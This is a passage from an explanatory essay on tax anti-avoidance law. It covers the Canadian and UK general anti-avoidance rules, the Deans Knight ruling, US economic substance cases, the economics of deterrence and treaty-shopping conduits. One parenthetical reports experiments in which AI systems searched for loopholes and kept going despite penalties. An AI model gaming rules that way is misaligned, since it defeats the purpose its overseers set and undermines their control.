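3. Did that transaction abuse the provisions of the act?

The court answers the third question by identifying the reason for the provision and then comparing the result of the transaction with it. The taxpayer has to disprove the tax benefit and prove a genuine non-tax purpose. The government has to prove clear abuse.

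Amendments that took effect in 2024 changed the second and third questions. Previously a transaction passed the second question if its primary purpose was something other than tax. Now it fails if a tax benefit was one of its main purposes, so a mostly commercial deal can still reach the third question. Under that question, a significant lack of economic substance is now an important consideration pointing toward abuse. One sign is that the taxpayer's chances of profit and loss hardly change. Another is that the expected tax benefit exceeds the expected return from everything else. Harbor shows both. But unlike the American statute, the Canadian one does not make a lack of substance decisive. Elliffe quotes an analysis by the tax scholar Jinyan Li and colleagues, who see the new test as a way to carry out Parliament's intent.

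### Where the answers differ

Two variations on the shelter separate the tests. In the first, the tax code calculates losses on a certain kind of contract by a fixed formula, and Harbor gets its $100 million loss from a single contract. In the second, Harbor loses money before tax on low-income housing, which the legislature wanted to subsidize. The likely results are:

| Test | Original shelter | Loss from a formula | Intended subsidy |
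|---|---|---|---|
| Step transaction | Loss disappears, unless the court requires a binding commitment | Nothing to merge, so the loss stands | No effect |
| US section 7701(o) | Harbor loses | Harbor loses if the doctrine is relevant | Harbor keeps the benefit if the doctrine is not relevant |
| Ramsay | Harbor loses if "loss" means a real loss | Loss may well stand | Harbor keeps the benefit |
| UK GAAR | Harbor loses | Harbor loses unless its claim is reasonably defensible | Harbor keeps the benefit |
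| Canadian GAAR | Harbor loses | Depends on the reason for the formula | Harbor keeps the benefit |

Crude tax shelters fail almost everywhere. Cases involving a statutory formula are harder, because a court has to decide whether the legislature wanted the formula itself or used it as a convenient measure of something else. The same question arises whenever someone gets around a bright-line rule.

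### Deans Knight: a contract that avoided a bright line

In late 2007 Forbes Medi-Tech, a drug and food-additive company in British Columbia, had enough cash for six months. It also had about $90 million in past losses and other tax deductions, which it could not use because it had no profits. The finance chief told the board that these might sell for 4 to 4.5 cents on the dollar.

A Canadian company can carry its losses forward for 20 years and deduct them from later profits. Under section 111(5) of the Income Tax Act, it loses that right if someone acquires control of it, unless it continues the same or a similar business. The courts had long read "control" as a bright line, meaning enough voting shares to elect a majority of the board. In 2008 Forbes and the venture capital firm Matco signed a contract that stayed just outside it:

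- Forbes moved its assets and debts to a new parent company, leaving a shell that held only the deductions.
- Matco paid about $3 million for a loan note that it could convert into 79 percent of the shell's shares but only 35 percent of the votes.
- The parent kept the other 65 percent of the votes. Matco guaranteed it at least $800,000 for those shares, whether or not it sold them.
- Without Matco's consent, the shell could not issue shares, pay dividends, sign contracts, or do anything except look into the new business that Matco would bring it.
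- If the parent rejected that business, it lost the $800,000. If anyone acquired control, it had to buy back the loan note and pay Matco another $1 million.

An agreement restricting the directors in this way would still have counted toward control if all the shareholders had signed it. So Matco's managing director bought 100 shares through a separate company that did not sign.

Matco then found Deans Knight Capital Management, a fund manager that wanted to buy cheap corporate debt after the financial crisis. The shell took the fund manager's name, raised more than $100 million from the public in 2009, and deducted nearly $65 million of the old losses and other items over four years. Its prospectus warned investors that the tax agency might challenge the deductions.

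By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, both sides accepted that nobody had acquired control in the legal sense. They disagreed only about abuse. Each court described the purpose of section 111(5) differently. The Tax Court thought the section was meant to stop newcomers from exploiting losses through "effective control". It ruled for the company because the parent had been free to keep its shares. The Federal Court of Appeal replaced "effective control" with "actual control" and found that Matco had it.

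Justice Rowe, writing for seven of the eight Supreme Court judges, said that both courts should have stated the reason for the old test instead of writing a new one. He said Parliament wanted to stop unrelated parties from acquiring a company to use its losses against the income of a different business, and voting control was a workable sign that this had happened. The court then checked the deal against that reason. The shell had new assets, new shareholders and a new business, and only its deductions connected it with its past. Matco had used contracts to decide who sat on the board, restrict what the board could do and take most of the financial value, which gave it the "functional equivalent" of control. The company lost the deductions. According to Deans Knight Income Corporation (2023), it also forfeited the roughly $21.6 million it had paid in advance toward the disputed tax.

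The ruling left the bright line in place. Rowe wrote that voting control remains the test under section 111(5), so a buyer with no tax motive can still count votes. Parliament has also kept amending the line. The first version, in 1958, applied when more than half of a company's shares went to people who had owned none at the end of the previous year. An adviser soon pointed out that a buyer could avoid this by buying one share before the year ended. In 2013 Parliament added a rule for buyers who take more than 75 percent of a company's share value while avoiding control for tax reasons. Matco's 79 percent would probably have crossed that threshold, but a later buyer could stay below it by taking 74 percent.

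### Finding a purpose

Rowe had good evidence of what Parliament wanted. In 1963 the finance minister, Walter Gordon, told the House of Commons that people were trafficking in the shares of defunct companies for their tax losses, and that Parliament had never intended this. Later amendments mostly extended the restriction.

Sometimes the purpose is clear from the rules themselves, without a minister's speech to explain it. Elliffe retells an example from the German scholar Christine Osterloh-Konrad. German taxpayers can deduct the interest on a loan to buy a flat they rent out, but not on a loan to buy their own home. Two families get around this restriction by buying identical flats in the same building, renting them to each other, and both deducting the interest.

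Other provisions give a court less evidence of their purpose. In 2005 the Supreme Court of Canada considered the case of Canada Trustco, a mortgage company that had bought truck trailers for $120 million, mostly with borrowed money, and leased them back through an intermediary. The court let the company claim depreciation on the full cost, though it had risked very little. Justice Côté recalled in *Deans Knight* that the judges had refused to rewrite "cost" to mean the amount economically at risk. Elliffe notes that some scholars think the purpose of a standalone provision is harder to establish than that of a complete regime. In a 2021 treaty case, the same court concluded that Canada had deliberately left a gap open.

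Suppose a court had to apply a GAAR to the $1 billion threshold in the invented AI law. A company that splits in two to escape the charge probably defeats the law's purpose, however the court defines it. A phone maker that stops charging for its AI assistant and raises the price of its phones is a harder case, because the answer depends on whether legislators wanted to tax sales of AI, the profits that AI makes possible, or large technology companies in general. Some legislators may have voted for the law because it would fund the monthly benefit, and others because the threshold would keep the charge off most businesses, so they might have agreed on little besides the number.

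This is the main weakness of purposive tests. They work best when the legislature has one specific aim and leaves evidence of it. A broad statement that the law exists "to share the benefits of AI" wouldn't help much with the phone maker.

### The objection from certainty

Côté, the only dissenter in *Deans Knight*, thought that section 111(5) was meant to restrict the use of losses only after a change in voting control. Parliament had created a looser test of control in 1988 and used it elsewhere in the act, but had not changed this section. She thought the gap was easy to foresee and that the majority was punishing a taxpayer for "walking through a door that Parliament intentionally left open". She also thought that "functional equivalence" had no known boundaries.

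Textualists, who hold that judges should apply the words a legislature enacted rather than its supposed aims, make a more general version of this argument. A statute is usually a compromise about how far to pursue an aim and what to sacrifice for it, so a judge who pursues the aim beyond the statute's words may undo the compromise.

Rowe answered that Parliament had a good reason to prefer voting control. A looser test could have caught a struggling company that depended on one demanding lender, even if the lender never used its influence. Choosing a simple measure to protect such companies does not mean approving of everyone who gets around it. This reasoning seems right for section 111(5), given the history, but it can't be right for every bright line, because sometimes the legislature does want to leave everything on the other side alone.

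A GAAR also gives judges an authority that Hand lacked in 1934, because the legislature has told them to look beyond the wording. Even a textualist should presumably follow that instruction, but the GAAR's own words may give judges little guidance. Elliffe points out that New Zealand's definition of tax avoidance, read literally, covers a tax lawyer who becomes an academic and pays less tax on a lower salary. Judges have had to use purpose to keep the rule within sensible limits. Elliffe argues that GAARs therefore need a different kind of interpretation, in which judges weigh fairness between taxpayers against commercial freedom and certainty. That is a candid account of what judges do, but it is unlikely to reassure anyone who shares Côté's concerns.

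People also need to know before they act whether the rule is likely to apply. York University's *The GAAR applied* (2023) accepts that the GAAR always brings some uncertainty, but concludes from the case that a result functionally equivalent to the one a provision aims to prevent will probably trigger it. Lanthier's *Deans Knight* welcomed the decision as a better balance, while Ding's *Blurred Lines* (2023) said it opened the way to a "results-driven" regime. The history of the case gives the critics some support, since three courts looked at the same contract, each stated the provision's purpose differently, and the company won in one court.

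Rowe replied that the uncertainty affects only a small group, because the GAAR reaches only deals done for tax reasons, mostly by sophisticated parties who can assess the risk. He pointed to the warning in the prospectus, but Côté answered that such warnings are routine. Rowe's reply has also become somewhat weaker since 2024, because the "one of the main purposes" test means that a larger number of ordinary business deals must be examined for abuse.

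Freedman, whom Elliffe also quotes on this, defends the trade-off. She wants a test that works for the compliant majority and is harder to manipulate than a completely certain one. The uncertainty deters less compliant taxpayers more when they have more to lose. If a failed scheme costs Harbor only its $1 million fee, because it would have owed the tax anyway, then a one-in-twenty chance of saving $21 million makes the scheme worthwhile.

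## What anti-avoidance law has achieved, and what it needs to work

A company that cares only about money will buy a shelter like Harbor's whenever it expects to gain on average. Let *S* be the tax that the scheme saves, *F* the promoter's fee, and *p* the chance that the tax authority finds the scheme and defeats it. If the authority also charges a penalty of *r* times the unpaid tax, the scheme pays when

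(1 − *p*) × *S* > *p* × *r* × *S* + *F*

The tax itself is missing from the right-hand side because the company would have owed it anyway. Harbor stood to save $21 million for a fee of $1 million, so its average gain would be:

| Penalty on the unpaid tax | *p* = 25% | *p* = 75% |
|---|---|---|
| None | $14.75 million | $4.25 million |
| 20% | $13.70 million | $1.10 million |
| 40% | $12.65 million | a loss of $2.05 million |

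A penalty does little when schemes usually succeed. At *p* = 25%, it would have to be about 280 percent of the unpaid tax to make the shelter unprofitable. With a 40 percent penalty, Harbor stops buying only once *p* passes 68 percent. The American rates for such cases are 20 and 40 percent, the British GAAR penalty can reach 60 percent, and Canada added a penalty to its GAAR only in 2024. (In experiments with AI systems that search for loopholes, penalties slowed the search without stopping it.)

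Real companies also pay lawyers and worry about bad publicity, and some executives dislike risk. Many companies will therefore stop earlier than the formula suggests.

### Canada's record in court

The probability *p* is the chance that the authority finds a scheme multiplied by the chance that it then wins. Canada has unusually good figures on how often the authority wins, because its revenue agency has kept count since the GAAR began in 1988.

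A Canadian auditor who wants to use the GAAR takes the case to a committee of officials from the revenue agency and the finance and justice departments. By September 2013 the committee had approved 897 of the 1,163 cases referred to it, or 77 percent, according to International Tax Review's *The Canadian General Anti-Avoidance Rule*. Few of these reached a judge. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Audit at a Glance* counted 54 cases in court, of which the government had won 28.

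If Harbor faced that 52 percent win rate, *p* could never exceed 52 percent, even if auditors found every scheme. Deterring Harbor would take a penalty of about 84 percent. But a crude shelter should lose much more often than that. Governments drop their weakest cases and taxpayers settle theirs, so judges mostly see disputes either side might win. The legal scholar George Priest and the economist Benjamin Klein argued in 1984 that this selection pulls win rates toward 50 percent, whatever the law requires. A rate near 50 percent is therefore weak evidence of how strict a GAAR is.

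The government won more often with practice. Knowledge Bureau's *CRA Gives Guidance on GAAR Rulings* (2013) reported that the government and taxpayers had each won 26 cases by June of that year. The government had won 18 cases and lost 13 since the Canada Trustco ruling of 2005, so before that ruling it had won only 8 of 21. The revenue agency credited its better understanding of the rule. In Osler's *Current assessing trends*, tax lawyers said the government had won 63 percent of cases in the Tax Court and 86 percent on appeal since an appeal court decision in 2018. They were speaking in 2019, so these percentages must rest on very few cases.

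American judges don't always side with the government in abuse cases either. The tax scholars Joshua Blank and Nancy Staudt studied US Supreme Court tax cases from 1909 to 2011 and found that the tax authority won 61 percent of those that involved blatant abuse and 68 percent of the others (Knowledge Bureau, 2012).

The Canadian rule operates mostly outside court. Goodmans' *Is Sham A Successful Argument For The Crown?* (2025) counted 82 court cases involving the GAAR since 1988, about two a year. The Canada Revenue Agency's *Follow-up to the appearance by the Department of Finance*, a written answer to a Senate committee, reported that auditors had considered using the rule in roughly 1,600 cases up to March 2021. At the hearing, a finance official said that the agency had used the GAAR to assess C$4.1 billion in tax between 2016 and 2021.

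Not all of the C$4.1 billion is extra revenue, because taxpayers can appeal and the total includes cases where the agency used the GAAR only as a fallback in case its main argument failed. Up to 2013, the GAAR was the fallback in 56 percent of the cases the committee approved. The agency says it doesn't track what it eventually collects under particular rules and can't feasibly work out the GAAR's share.

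### The British panel

HMRC, the British tax authority, must normally consult the GAAR's independent panel before cancelling a tax advantage. Tax Adviser's *A review of cases that have gone to the GAAR panel* (2022) found 19 published opinions from the rule's first nine years. At least 80 percent of them concerned contrived ways of paying employees or directors. By then HMRC had used the opinions to issue more than 3,700 notices, because one opinion can cover everyone who bought the same scheme.

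Up to April 2019 the panel had agreed with HMRC in every case. It agreed again in 2026 over a plan to avoid inheritance tax by giving company shares to an employee trust (HMRC, *GAAR Advisory Panel opinion of 30 January 2026*, 2026) and over a scheme for disguising pay (HMRC, *GAAR Advisory Panel opinion of 29 July 2026*, 2026). The panel may not have agreed every time, because Chartered Accountants Ireland's *GAAR Advisory Panel opinions* mentions an opinion on when certain ways of repaying a loan from one's own company may not be abusive. Outsiders can't see the complete record, since HMRC publishes an opinion only if it can hide the taxpayer's identity (HMRC, *Tax avoidance*, 2017).

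HMRC chooses which cases to send to the panel, and it has mostly sent easy ones. The panel said in 2021 that its latest conclusion "should come as no surprise", since it had seen so many similar schemes. Its opinions show that three experts can reliably recognize a crude scheme, but show much less about how well they can judge arrangements on which reasonable people disagree. Tax Adviser suggests that HMRC may not be using the rule enough.

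### Has avoidance fallen?

HMRC estimates a "tax gap" each year, the difference between the tax people should pay and what they do pay. In HMRC's *Tax gaps* (2024), avoidance schemes marketed mainly to individuals accounted for 4.7 percent of the gap in personal taxes in 2018–19 and 3.8 percent in 2022–23. In money, that is a fall from about £0.6 billion to £0.5 billion, almost all of it in the first year. The share kept falling after that mainly because other parts of the gap grew. HMRC did not yet have enough data for the years after 2019–20, so it projected the earlier estimate forward. It rates the uncertainty of the avoidance estimate as "very high".

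The number of people using avoidance schemes also appears to have fallen. ICAEW's *HMRC releases tax avoidance scheme summary* reports a steady decline from a record high in 2017–18 to about 31,000 in 2020–21. But HMRC can count only the schemes it knows about, and its broader estimates can change a lot in a year. ICAEW's *Tax gap widens to 6.4% of total tax liabilities* (2026) reports that HMRC raised its estimate of the whole tax gap for 2023–24 from 5.3 percent of all tax due to 6 percent.

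Even if the decline is real, the GAAR may not have caused it, because Parliament gave HMRC other powers against many of the same schemes in the same decade. From 2014, HMRC could make users of some schemes pay the disputed tax before a court had decided the case, and in 2019 a new charge applied to people who had received their pay as loans. The GAAR also covers corporation tax, yet HMRC's *Tax gap 2024-25 estimated at 6.4%* reports that the corporation tax gap has increased to 18.1 percent. This doesn't show that the GAAR failed, because the gap includes mistakes, fraud and unpaid bills as well as avoidance.

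The effect of a GAAR is hard to isolate because governments seldom adopt one at random or on its own. A researcher could compare companies in countries that adopt a GAAR with similar companies elsewhere, and measure whether the first group starts to pay more tax on the same profits. But Canada passed its rule after avoidance had cost it a great deal of revenue, so a simple comparison might associate the GAAR with more avoidance. The European Union required every member state to have a GAAR for corporate tax from 2019, but the same directive also limited deductions for interest and taxed some profits of foreign subsidiaries. Any of these rules could have caused a rise in tax payments after 2019.

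A successful GAAR also prevents some schemes from ever being sold, and nobody records those. Reliable evidence on how much tax a GAAR raises by itself is therefore scarce. The court and panel records show that governments can use these rules to defeat schemes that taxpayers have already used, which is a narrower achievement than reducing avoidance overall.

### Two American rulings on relevance

Two courts have recently interpreted the undefined word "relevant" in the US statute on economic substance, and the government won both cases.

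In *Patel v. Commissioner*, a couple had deducted payments to supposed "micro-captives", small insurers owned by the people they insure. If the insurance is genuine, the business can deduct the premiums, and the insurer may owe no tax on them. The US Tax Court had already refused the deductions, and in November 2025 it had to decide whether the couple also owed the penalty for a transaction without economic substance.

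The judges unanimously held that a court must decide, as a separate question, whether the doctrine is relevant before it looks at economic change and business purpose. To decide this, they examined how earlier courts had applied the doctrine to the kind of deduction in dispute. They found the doctrine relevant, decided that the arrangement had no economic substance, and upheld a 40 percent penalty.

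*Liberty Global v. United States* involved a much larger company and a drafting mistake. A 2017 tax law let American companies deduct certain dividends from foreign subsidiaries, and a companion provision taxed some foreign profits more heavily, but the two provisions took effect at different times. Davis Polk's *Divided 10th Circuit affirms District Court economic substance doctrine* describes how the telecommunications group Liberty Global planned a restructuring in 2018, called "Project Soy", to exploit the gap. It changed the corporate form and capital structure of some of its companies and sold a subsidiary before the last day of the tax year. Liberty Global claimed the deduction for the $2.4 billion in foreign earnings this generated and asked for a tax refund of about $110 million.

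The Treasury had first tried to close the gap with a regulation, which the trial judge struck down in 2022 because officials had issued it without the required public comment. The government then relied on the economic substance doctrine, and in 2023 the same judge ruled in its favor, holding that the doctrine's relevance was not a separate question.

In April 2026 the federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit upheld the result, two to one. Proskauer's *In Liberty Global, the Tenth Circuit Leaves Taxpayers with an Opinion* quotes the majority as finding the doctrine relevant at least where a taxpayer tries to "mechanically utilize" the tax code for "a benefit not intended by Congress". The company asked all the court's active judges to rehear the case, and in August they declined.

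Judge Allison Eid, joined by two colleagues, dissented in the Tenth Circuit's *Liberty Global v. United States* (2026). Eid accepted that the company had set out to exploit a loophole, but wanted a real threshold test based on past cases, like the Tax Court's. She has a good argument, because if a court can call the doctrine relevant whenever it thinks Congress did not intend a benefit, the threshold excludes very little that the government would want to challenge. But a test based on past cases favors whoever invents a new kind of scheme, since no court will have applied the doctrine to it yet.

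Results may also differ by state. The Tax Court hears cases from the whole country, but it follows the appeals court for the taxpayer's region if that court has ruled on the point. The Tenth Circuit's reading applies to a company in Colorado, while the reading in *Patel* applies to a company in a state whose appeals court hasn't ruled. Payers can take advantage of such differences, as Johnson & Johnson did when it chose Texas.

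### Making schemes easier to find

If Harbor's promoter sells the shelter quietly and the tax return shows only an ordinary-looking currency loss, the authority's chance of winning in court hardly matters. Many governments therefore require someone to report schemes in advance. *Indicator deep dive* (Michel, 2026), a study for the campaign group Tax Justice Network, traces the idea to a 1984 US rule for promoters of tax shelters. From 2000, American taxpayers also had to report any transaction on a list published by the authorities, and later any with certain warning signs, known as "hallmarks".

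Some hallmarks describe how the adviser sells the scheme, for example by requiring the client to keep it confidential or by charging a fee that depends on the tax saved. Others describe what the scheme does, such as exploiting old losses. Hallmarks of the first kind can catch a scheme that no official has seen before. A listed transaction is easier to recognize, but officials can list it only after discovering it.

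These rules have not spread steadily. In 2015 the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, recommended mandatory reporting, but few countries responded. An EU directive, DAC6, then made reporting compulsory for certain cross-border arrangements. But in November 2026 Michel reported that mandatory reporting had declined while AI was creating new problems for tax transparency. Europe's rules may also change further. According to EY (2026), the Commission expects to revise DAC6 and is looking for ways to reduce the burden on companies.

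AI could also weaken the hallmarks. If a company's own AI system designs a scheme, there may be no promoter to report it, no confidentiality agreement and no fee tied to the tax saved. A reporting duty would then have to fall on the company and depend on what the scheme does.

#### Why the guilty seldom volunteer

American law rewards disclosure by setting the penalty at 20 percent if the taxpayer properly discloses the transaction and 40 percent if not. The judges in *Patel* held that the disclosure must come with the tax return, as Tax Controversy 360's *Tax Court confirms codified economic substance doctrine requires threshold relevancy determination* (2025) explains. Otherwise a taxpayer could wait to see whether they were audited, and only then disclose to get the lower rate.

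The discount still wouldn't persuade Harbor to disclose. Suppose Harbor would lose the dispute nine times out of ten once the authority knew about the shelter. If it disclosed, the authority would certainly look, and Harbor would lose about $2.7 million on average, even at the 20 percent rate. If it kept quiet and had a one-in-four chance of discovery, it would gain about $13.4 million on average, even at the 40 percent rate. So the discount mainly attracts companies that expect an audit anyway or think they can win. To learn about the other schemes, the authority needs to penalize companies that don't disclose or get the information from someone else.

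#### Going after the promoters

Promoters are often the best people to pursue, because a few of them can supply many customers. HMRC believes that 20 to 30 promoters are behind most of the schemes on sale in the UK. With 31,000 individual users, that is more than a thousand customers per promoter. Promoters usually keep their fees when a scheme fails, so penalties on customers reduce promoters' profits only if they deter people from buying.

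The deterrence formula assumes a buyer who calculates the odds, but some buyers may not. Tax Adviser describes the danger of promoters selling schemes to moderately paid nurses and teachers, who may have little idea what they are joining. HMRC publishes a list of schemes and promoters, partly to warn such people and partly to encourage existing users to leave.

The British government has tightened the rules on promoters. Since March 18, 2026, HMRC has not had to go to court before fining anyone who fails to disclose a scheme, according to Bloomberg Tax's *UK Tax Authority Issues Guidance on Avoidance Scheme Penalties* (2026). Stronger measures in an HMRC policy paper (2025) include a power to ban the promotion of specified schemes, backed by a criminal offense, and notices that order other businesses to stop supplying a promoter. Ross Martin's *Criminal sanctions warranted for promoters of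 tax avoidance* reports that the government has also decided to make failing to disclose a scheme a crime. It is too early to tell whether these powers have reduced sales of schemes.

### Auditors and the burden of proof

Tax authorities need staff to read the disclosures. The British government has committed £1.7 billion to hire 5,500 more compliance staff and 2,400 people to collect debts. TaxWatch's *State of Tax Administration 2025* (2025) reports that HMRC's compliance work brought in or protected £48 billion in 2024–25, up 15 percent in a year. HMRC calculated that figure itself, and it covers every kind of underpayment, not only avoidance.

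By contrast, the US shrank its tax agency. The Internal Revenue Service had about 103,000 employees at the start of 2025 and about 77,000 by May, according to the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration. The agency won a broader doctrine in *Liberty Global* the following year, but auditors have to examine a shelter before the agency can use any doctrine against it.

Canada's experience suggests that management matters as well as numbers. The Auditor General found in 2014 that the revenue agency had not fully tested its method for identifying risky taxpayers, so it could not be sure it was auditing the right ones. A third of the GAAR committee's decisions from the period under review had no written record. Court cases took years, and meanwhile the agency had to keep finding and reassessing other taxpayers who had copied the plan in dispute.

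AI is likely to put more strain on auditors by making tax schemes cheaper to buy. Cheaper advice would make little difference to Harbor, because its $1 million fee is small beside the $21 million saving. With a 40 percent penalty, removing the fee would raise its break-even *p* only from 68 to 71 percent. But a shopkeeper who could save $50,000 would never pay $1 million for a scheme and might well pay $1,000. If an office can examine 1,000 schemes a year and the number in use rises from 2,000 to 10,000, the chance of an audit falls from one in two to one in ten. Tax authorities can use AI too, perhaps to compare millions of returns for signs of a common scheme.

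The invented AI law has an advantage here because it might apply to only a few dozen companies. Officials could examine each one every year, so *p* would depend almost entirely on whether the state won in court. The company with $1.2 billion in AI revenue can escape a $120 million charge by splitting in two. If the split costs $10 million and the penalty is 40 percent, the company has a reason to split unless the state wins more than about 65 percent of the time. At Canada's rate of 52 percent, it would gain roughly $23 million on average by splitting.

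So the drafters of such a law should probably focus mostly on winning in court. A specific statement of purpose would help, for the reasons that decided *Deans Knight*. The burden of proof also matters, because whoever bears it loses when the evidence is evenly balanced. Canada requires the taxpayer to prove its purpose and the government to prove abuse. That split seems sensible for an AI levy, because a company knows why it reorganized and holds the documents, while the state is better placed to explain what the law was for.

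### The costs

Uncertainty is the most common complaint about these rules, and recent cases support it. In early 2026 Canada's Federal Court of Appeal heard the case of a private company that had moved its legal home abroad before selling shares, to escape a tax that applied only to Canadian-controlled private companies. The Tax Court had decided, after 57 pages of analysis, that this was not abusive. The appeal judges unanimously disagreed, and Blakes' *The First Five FCA Tax Decisions of 2026* (2026) cites the reversal as an example of the uncertainty of GAAR litigation. Canada's 2024 amendments will add to the uncertainty for a while. Canadian Accountant notes that tax disputes take years to decide, so lawyers had no rulings on the new wording to guide them.

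Uncertainty does more harm when a penalty is automatic. *Tax Court Addresses Economic Substance and Disclosure Penalties in Micro-Captive Case* (2025) explains that the American penalty is a strict liability penalty, so it applies whatever the taxpayer intended. A business owner who honestly relied on a lawyer's advice owes the same 40 percent as one who knew the transaction had no economic substance. In May 2026 the Tax Court applied the penalty to Curtis Kadau, the owner of a metal-coating business who had used a micro-captive, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Microcaptive Case Warrants Harsher Tax Penalties, Court Says* (2026). Strict liability prevents promoters from selling a favorable legal opinion as insurance against penalties, but it also makes the meaning of "relevant" matter much more to people who thought they were obeying the law.

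A broad test also lets officials choose whom to pursue. *Documenting Business Purpose After IRS 10th Circ. Win*, by Crowell & Moring, a law firm that advises companies, says that American examiners began to raise economic substance more often without clear guidance on when it was relevant. After the April ruling, a litigator at a taxpayers' group predicted in Bloomberg Tax's *Liberty Global Seen Boosting IRS on Economic Substance Doctrine* (2026) that the IRS would become more aggressive. These critics have clients or causes to defend, but outsiders would find it hard to check whether officials use such powers evenly. TaxWatch says that HMRC systematically refuses to release some data on its use of powers and penalties.

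The British cases suggest one way a GAAR can come to be used unevenly. The ICAEW summary gives an estimate of £0.6 billion lost to corporation tax avoidance, about as much as marketed schemes for individuals cost, yet most of the panel's published opinions concern employment schemes. HMRC may have good reasons for this, since one opinion on a mass-marketed scheme can deal with thousands of users, while a large company's arrangement is usually unique and its lawyers will contest every step. Even so, a GAAR could end up working better against people who bought a standard scheme than against those who could afford a custom one.

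Good advice also helps at the other stages. Covington's *Tenth Circuit Grants US Win on Economic Substance* (2026) tells companies to define the scope of a transaction carefully and to think through what they disclose on their returns. A company that follows this advice will have prepared its defense before an auditor arrives. Richard Posner pointed out long ago that the better-off side can spend more on a lawsuit. This matters especially when a test has many factors, because each factor gives a lawyer something to argue about.

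Some of the methods that raise *p* for payers would be dangerous if a benefits office used them on recipients. Appeals against HMRC's new disclosure fines go to an "impartial officer" in the authority's own legal group. That may be tolerable for a promoter with lawyers and savings, and a strict penalty on a large company's unpaid tax won't leave anyone hungry. But automatic demands for money did great harm to Dutch parents. A benefits office should have to prove its case to someone outside the office before it may recover money or impose a penalty.

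## Tax treaties: a beneficiary class defended by both kinds of rule

The tax rules in the last two sections mostly determine what someone owes. A tax treaty also determines who may owe less, so it is the closest parallel in tax law to a beneficiary rule. Two countries agree to tax each other's residents less on certain income, so that investors do not pay full tax twice. The residents of the two countries are the beneficiary class, and the government that gives up the revenue is in effect the payer.

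Outsiders can join this class easily, because a company can become a resident almost anywhere. An investor from a third country sets up a company in one of the treaty countries, and that company collects the income and passes it on. Tax lawyers call this form of dilution treaty shopping, and the company in the middle a conduit. Since the 1970s governments have tried to keep conduits out with fixed lines, tests of purpose, or both.

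### What a conduit costs and what it saves

Suppose a company in Country A pays a $100 million dividend to its owner in Country C. Country A charges a 25 percent withholding tax on dividends to foreigners, so the company must withhold $25 million for the tax office. Country A has no treaty with Country C, but its treaty with Country B cuts the rate to 5 percent. The owner routes the dividend through a conduit company in Country B, which doesn't tax the money coming in or going out. Country A now collects $5 million, and the owner saves $20 million.

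The conduit needs an address, a local director or two and a set of accounts. If *D* is the dividend and *C* the yearly cost of running the conduit, the arrangement pays when

(0.25 − 0.05) × *D* > *C*

A conduit that costs $200,000 a year saves more than it costs if the yearly dividend is above $1 million. If Country A required a real office and staff, and this raised the yearly cost to $3 million, a conduit would still save money on any yearly dividend above $15 million.

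As with Harbor's shelter, the risk of losing in court deters very little unless there is a penalty. Spending $200,000 to save $20 million is worthwhile if the chance of success is better than one in a hundred.

### The beneficial owner

Since 1977 the OECD's model treaty, which many countries copy, has reserved the lower tax rate on dividends for a recipient who is their "beneficial owner". Treaties seldom define the term. The OECD explained in its 2003 commentary that a company does not normally qualify if its powers over the income are so narrow that it merely administers the money for someone else.

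The leading cases come from Denmark. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *T Danmark* (2019) describes what an American group, which the court calls Y, did in 2005:

1. In May the group's Bermuda company set up Y Cyprus, with $2,000 of paid-up capital.
2. In September Y Cyprus bought the group's Danish subsidiary from the Bermuda company for €90 million and paid with an IOU.
3. On October 27 the Danish subsidiary paid Y Cyprus a dividend of €76 million.
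4. The next day Y Cyprus sent the same sum to Bermuda to repay part of its debt.

Denmark has no tax treaty with Bermuda and would have taxed a direct payment at 28 percent, for a tax of about €21 million. Y Cyprus paid its directors $571 in one financial year and $915 in the next.

A Danish appeals tribunal found that Y Cyprus was not the beneficial owner of the dividends it received and so could not use Denmark's treaty with Cyprus. But an EU directive separately exempted dividends between companies in different member states and did not mention beneficial ownership, so the tribunal let that exemption stand.

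The Court of Justice held that, under a general principle of EU law, no one may rely on that law for abusive ends. National authorities must refuse the exemption in cases of abuse, even if no statute or treaty requires it. De Broe and Gommers (2019), in *Danish Dynamite*, call this ruling and its companion ruling groundbreaking because the court had not previously confirmed that the principle applies to the direct tax directives.

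To prove abuse, an authority has to show that the arrangement meets the rule's conditions without achieving its purpose, and that someone created those conditions artificially to get the advantage. The court listed signs that a company is a conduit:

- It passes on all or nearly all of the dividend soon after receiving it.
- It makes hardly any taxable profit.
- Its staff, premises and spending do not suggest a real business.
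- The group set up the structure at about the time of a major change in tax law.

The authority does not have to identify the real owner. The court reasoned that this might be impossible when the chain runs through countries outside the EU.

Denmark's Supreme Court decided the case in January 2023. According to EY's *Danish Supreme Court issues rulings on beneficial ownership* (2023), the judges agreed that Y Cyprus was a conduit. But Y's ultimate parent was in the United States, and under the two countries' treaty Denmark would not have taxed dividends that belonged to the parent. The court decided that the €76 million did not belong to the parent, because the money had stayed in Bermuda for about five months before anyone decided to pay it onward. A later dividend of about €12 million escaped tax because the company proved that it was part of a payment to the American parent. The court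 below had also found that Y Cyprus, which had almost no costs, was a conduit, but it reached the opposite result on both dividends because it disagreed about whom they belonged to.

In the companion case, private equity funds held a Danish company through Luxembourg. Luxembourg's tax office had certified that the Luxembourg company was the beneficial owner, but the Danish courts gave the certificate no weight. Like the banks that measured their own risk, Luxembourg had an interest in the answer, because conduit companies bring it business. According to a summary on Mondaq, Denmark's Supreme Court has also ruled for the tax ministry in a case where a Luxembourg company immediately passed a dividend to shareholders in Panama.

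All of these conduits handed the money on, or had owners who expected them to. An owner willing to wait can leave the dividend in the conduit for a few years and let its directors invest it, which gives the conduit real power over the income. The OECD recognized as early as 1986 that conduits could satisfy the requirement fairly easily.

### Limitation on benefits

A limitation-on-benefits clause, or LOB, applies fixed tests to the company that claims the treaty rate. Individuals, governments and companies whose shares trade regularly on a local stock exchange usually qualify automatically. Other companies have several ways to qualify. The main tests in American treaties work roughly like this:

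- Ownership: for at least half the year, residents who themselves qualify must hold at least half of the company's votes and value.
- Base erosion: less than half of the company's gross income may go to people who don't qualify, in the form of tax-deductible payments such as interest and royalties.
- Active business: the company runs a real business in its home country, and the income is connected with that business. Managing its own investments does not count.

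A company must pass both the ownership and base-erosion tests, or pass the active-business test. The base-erosion test blocks an obvious way around the ownership test. Without it, an outsider could give all the shares to residents of Country B, then lend the company money at an interest rate high enough to take all its profit, leaving nothing in the company for the residents. Matco similarly separated votes from value in *Deans Knight*.

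The conduit in the example fails because its owner lives in Country C and it has no business. A tax official can establish both facts from a share register and accounts, without considering why the company exists or how long it kept the money.

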